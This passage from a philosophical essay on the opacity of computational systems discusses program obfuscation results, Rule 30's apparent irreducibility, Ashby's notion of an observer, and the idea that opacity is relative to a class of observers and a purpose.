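The left side is the difference between how often *A* and *S* answer "yes", and the superscript means that *S* can only query *C*. On the right, |*C*| is the program's length and α is a negligible amount, which eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any fixed power of the length. Both observers must be efficient, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.

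No method can do this for every program. Two programs help explain why a program's text can reveal more than any feasible number of queries. The first outputs a secret string of twenty random letters when given a secret password, also of twenty random letters, and outputs "no" for any other input. The second takes the text of any other program, runs it on the password, and reports whether it outputs the secret string.

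Suppose someone wants to know whether the first program is genuine or a dud that always answers "no". If they have its text, however badly scrambled, they can give it to the second program and read the report. Someone who can only query the two programs would have to guess one of the secrets, each of which has about 2 × 10²⁸ possible forms. Trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take some 630 billion years.

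Barak and colleagues constructed a family of functions with a similar feature. Anyone who has a program for one of these functions can efficiently answer a certain yes-or-no question about it, but anyone limited to efficient querying can do little better than guess. The construction can start from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time. It also covers obfuscators that make random choices and sometimes get an output wrong, provided that for every input the scrambled program is very likely to agree with the original.

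The impossibility result means that no single method can obfuscate every program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample somewhat contrived, and they do not claim that every program must reveal its secrets. Cryptography Engineering's *Cryptographic obfuscation and 'unhackable' software* (2014) raises the opposite difficulty by asking what it would mean to obfuscate a program that people can learn completely from its inputs and outputs. The agency's rule is nearly such a case. A list of its eight verdicts would be a perfect obfuscation, since it hides the point for a reference and reveals nothing that the journalist could not find out. Barak and colleagues observe that such a list would work for any program with inputs of a fixed length, if its length doesn't matter. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, the list would have 2¹⁰⁰ lines.

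Cryptographers have since pursued a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody should be able to tell which of them a scrambled version came from. According to Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*, the Ethereum co-founder wrote in June 2026 that a secure and usable version was still out of reach. If someone achieves it, opening a black box will sometimes not reveal which mechanism its maker started with.

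Obfuscation does not fit the usual division between extrinsic and intrinsic opacity. A trained observer who has every line of a well-scrambled program still cannot understand it, so its opacity is by definition intrinsic. But someone scrambled the program to keep a secret, and deliberate secrecy is the first of Burrell's sources of opacity. A court could remove the opacity by ordering the maker either to give the observer the original or to replace the scrambled program with it. If the maker has deleted the original and forgotten how it worked, neither remedy is possible, even though the scrambled program is the same.

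### A simple rule that people seem to have to run

A row of squares is white except for one black square in the middle. The colour of each square in the next row depends on the square directly above it and that square's two neighbours. If the left neighbour is white, the new square is black when at least one of the other two is black, and white otherwise. If the left neighbour is black, the new square is white when at least one of the other two is black, and black otherwise.

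The middle squares of the first eight rows are black, black, white, black, black, black, white and white. Stephen Wolfram, who studied this rule and named it Rule 30, calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can get its result with much less work than it takes to run it. Rule 30 seems to be irreducible, but failing to find a shortcut does not prove that there isn't one.

By the millionth row, the first black square can affect 10¹² squares. A person filling in one per second would need about 32,000 years to complete them, and a computer filling in a billion per second would need 17 minutes. A faster observer can therefore predict more rows. But if there is no shortcut, even that observer has to run the rule, and there will always be rows that nobody has reached. Replacing the system cannot help, since the observer would have to predict the same rows for any replacement that produces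 them.

Nothing here is secret. A child can learn the rule, and the three squares above each square completely explain its colour. The system is opaque to someone who wants to predict a distant square, but not to someone who wants to know why a given square is black. Burrell's "scale and complexity" fits this case badly, because the system is very simple and only its behaviour is complicated.

Barak and colleagues warn against concluding that the only useful thing anyone can do with a program is run it. Some results from the theory of computing seem to imply this, such as the result that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But the tree that accepts odd numbers is a counterexample, since one can predict all its verdicts without following a single branch.

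### What Ashby's concept captures

Ashby described an observer by the inputs they can set, the outputs they can tell apart and the variables they choose. This description only partly covers how the cases differ.

| Difference | Does the concept capture it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing access | Yes | The applicant cannot see the agency's rule |
| Coarse discrimination | Yes | The applicant sees "refused" but not the number of points |
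| Choice of variables | Yes | One reader follows a single path through the tree, another compares all the verdicts |
| Training | Only if "observer" includes knowledge | The citizen cannot read the tax program |
| Speed and memory | Only if "observer" includes computing power | The person cannot reach the millionth row |
| Whether someone hid the mechanism or nobody knows it | No | A scrambled program and a deep network may be equally hard to read |
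| Whether any short accurate description exists | No | One tree accepts odd numbers, the other follows coin tosses |
| Whether the model's categories match human ones | No | A network may group photographs in a way for which people have no word |

The difference between hidden and unknown mechanisms matters most to people who have to do something about them. Digressions Impressions' *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* concludes, citing Burrell, that policy should consider the source of the opacity. A court can order the agency to disclose its rule, but an order to disclose how a deep network works may require knowledge that nobody has. One could describe this in Ashby's terms by adding the maker as a second observer who knows the mechanism, but that wouldn't show whether the maker had concealed it or nobody had ever asked.

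Ashby's homomorphisms are close to short descriptions, because they show when an observer can treat many states as one and still predict the next state. If the odd-number tree takes its answers one at a time, it only has to track whether the number of yeses so far is odd or even. But a system with many states can also have a short description, and Ashby gave his observers tables without a way to measure how briefly they could be written down. For example, a ring of 100 squares that follows Rule 30 can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states, so a full table of its changes would have 2¹⁰⁰ lines, while the rule takes a few sentences.

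Ashby's groupings can show that a network separates photographs that an observer groups together, but not whether the observer could learn the network's categories or whether those categories correspond to anything outside the network.

### Could a powerful enough observer understand anything?

Some people would reject the idea of intrinsic opacity. Somebody with enough time could follow every step a computer takes, so for any program there could be an observer with enough memory, speed and knowledge to understand it. If the opacity would disappear for that observer, the argument goes, it was never intrinsic to the program.

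The first part is reasonable for a finite network, which always completes its calculation. It is less secure for programs in general, because no computer, however fast, can use one method to determine whether any given program will ever stop. Following every step also differs from understanding, but we can grant that an observer with unlimited knowledge would do both.

The conclusion still does not follow. Intrinsic opacity, as defined above, is what remains for a *trained* observer with full access, and such an observer might still fail to understand a system that an imaginary being with unlimited memory could understand. Greif likewise denies that essential opacity, the kind an agent cannot overcome given its nature, must hold in every logically possible world.

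A property can depend on the system even if it disappears for some observers. Solubility, for example, varies with the solvent. About 360 grams of table salt will dissolve in a litre of water at room temperature, but hardly any will dissolve in cooking oil. Yet salt in a jar is still soluble in water, and chemists explain this by its structure, a lattice of charged particles that water molecules can pull apart. Philosophers call such a property a disposition because it has a basis in the thing but shows itself only under certain conditions.

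Opacity can require an observer and also have a basis in the system. Gold resists water partly because of its own properties, even though a mixture of nitric and hydrochloric acid dissolves it. Similarly, the length of the coin-toss tree could still be part of the reason people can't summarise it, even if another being could understand it at a glance.

In *Joint Stockholm Uppsala seminar in the phil of science*, Grünke asks whether the opacity of machine learning in particle physics is entirely "contingent on the nature of cognitive agents". If opacity is like solubility, all of it is contingent on some agent, but for each kind of agent, something about the system may explain why that agent fails to understand it.

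The comparison is limited because observers differ and learn, while samples of pure water are much alike. A chemist can also drop salt into water and see whether it dissolves, but anyone who tests opacity has to decide which task would prove understanding.

### Opacity relative to a class of observers

Observers differ, so a claim about opacity should specify which observers it covers. A system is opaque to a class of observers, for a given purpose, if no member of the class could get the knowledge that purpose requires with the stated access, time and equipment. For example, the purpose might be to write a tree's exact rule on one page, and the class might be everyone who has the whole tree, any computer they like and a year to work. The coin-toss tree is opaque to that class for that purpose, but the odd-number tree isn't, because some member could find the sentence that states its rule.

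Cryptographers already define a virtual black box by specifying the observers (all efficient ones), their access (the program's text or only queries) and their purpose (answering a yes-or-no question). This precision made Barak and colleagues' proof possible. However, the definition cannot be applied directly to a single network, because "efficient" describes how the work grows as programs get longer, and a single program has only one length.

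A claim of opacity applies to a class of observers, and facts about the system explain why it holds for all of them. For the coin-toss tree, the explanation is description length, since its exact rule is too long to fit on any member's page. Length does not explain the opacity of Rule 30 or the scrambled program, because both may have very short descriptions. Observers fail in those cases because it takes too much work to get the answer they want from the text they have. A good explanation of opacity will therefore usually mention both length and work.

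*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* questions whether such measures from computer science, including Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces a given object), suit the study of how networks learn. There is also a practical reason for doubt, because no general procedure can find that length. Failing to find a short description proves very little about whether one exists, although finding one would settle the question. Similarly, when people say that a trained network is opaque to every engineer, their evidence is usually that no engineer has understood it so far.

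Greif might object to this search for a basis, since he does not think essential opacity is firmly grounded in the properties of the process. But a basis explains the relation between process and observer without replacing it, just as chemists who explain why salt dissolves by describing its particles still have to mention water.

A more serious objection is that somebody has to choose the class of observers. A company can call its network transparent by choosing a hundred engineers with a data centre and a year to study it, while a critic can call the same network opaque by choosing the general public. Both claims may be true, so whether the network counts as opaque seems to depend on what the person choosing the class wants to show.

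The purpose limits which class of observers we can choose. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs*, defines opacity by whether the person who makes the decision, or bears responsibility for it, can survey the steps in time. By that standard, a hundred engineers with a year are the wrong class when a doctor has to decide within five minutes. *Public Constitutional AI* is about whether the public can judge the fairness of decisions and hold those in power to account, so its class must include ordinary citizens. For other purposes, a small class may be enough. *What's happening inside the black box* suggests having auditors examine algorithms on the public's behalf, much as regulators examine medicines that patients could not assess themselves.

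The required knowledge can also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Sullivan argues that values other than the pursuit of knowledge affect the problem of opacity even when researchers' interests stay the same, because a greater risk from error requires more transparency. The same engineers studying the same weights could thus find a network clear enough for sorting holiday photographs but too opaque for diagnosing tumours. No fact about the network can determine how much risk people should accept, so choosing the class and purpose remains partly a moral and political decision.

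Schliesser deliberately sets aside the question of whether opacity comes from physical reality or merely from a calculation of costs and benefits. Stating the budget helps answer it. If ten more engineers could explain a program by next year, it is opaque because someone decided not to pay them. The coin-toss tree is opaque for some reason other than money if no number of engineers could fit it on a page.

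A defender of the non-relational view may reply that nobody needs to mention the class of observers once everyone knows which one is meant. People call salt soluble without mentioning water, and for everyday purposes they can call a system opaque without mentioning the observers. But a claim about what engineers cannot understand also needs a date, because they may have better tools next year, while water will still dissolve about as much salt as it does now.
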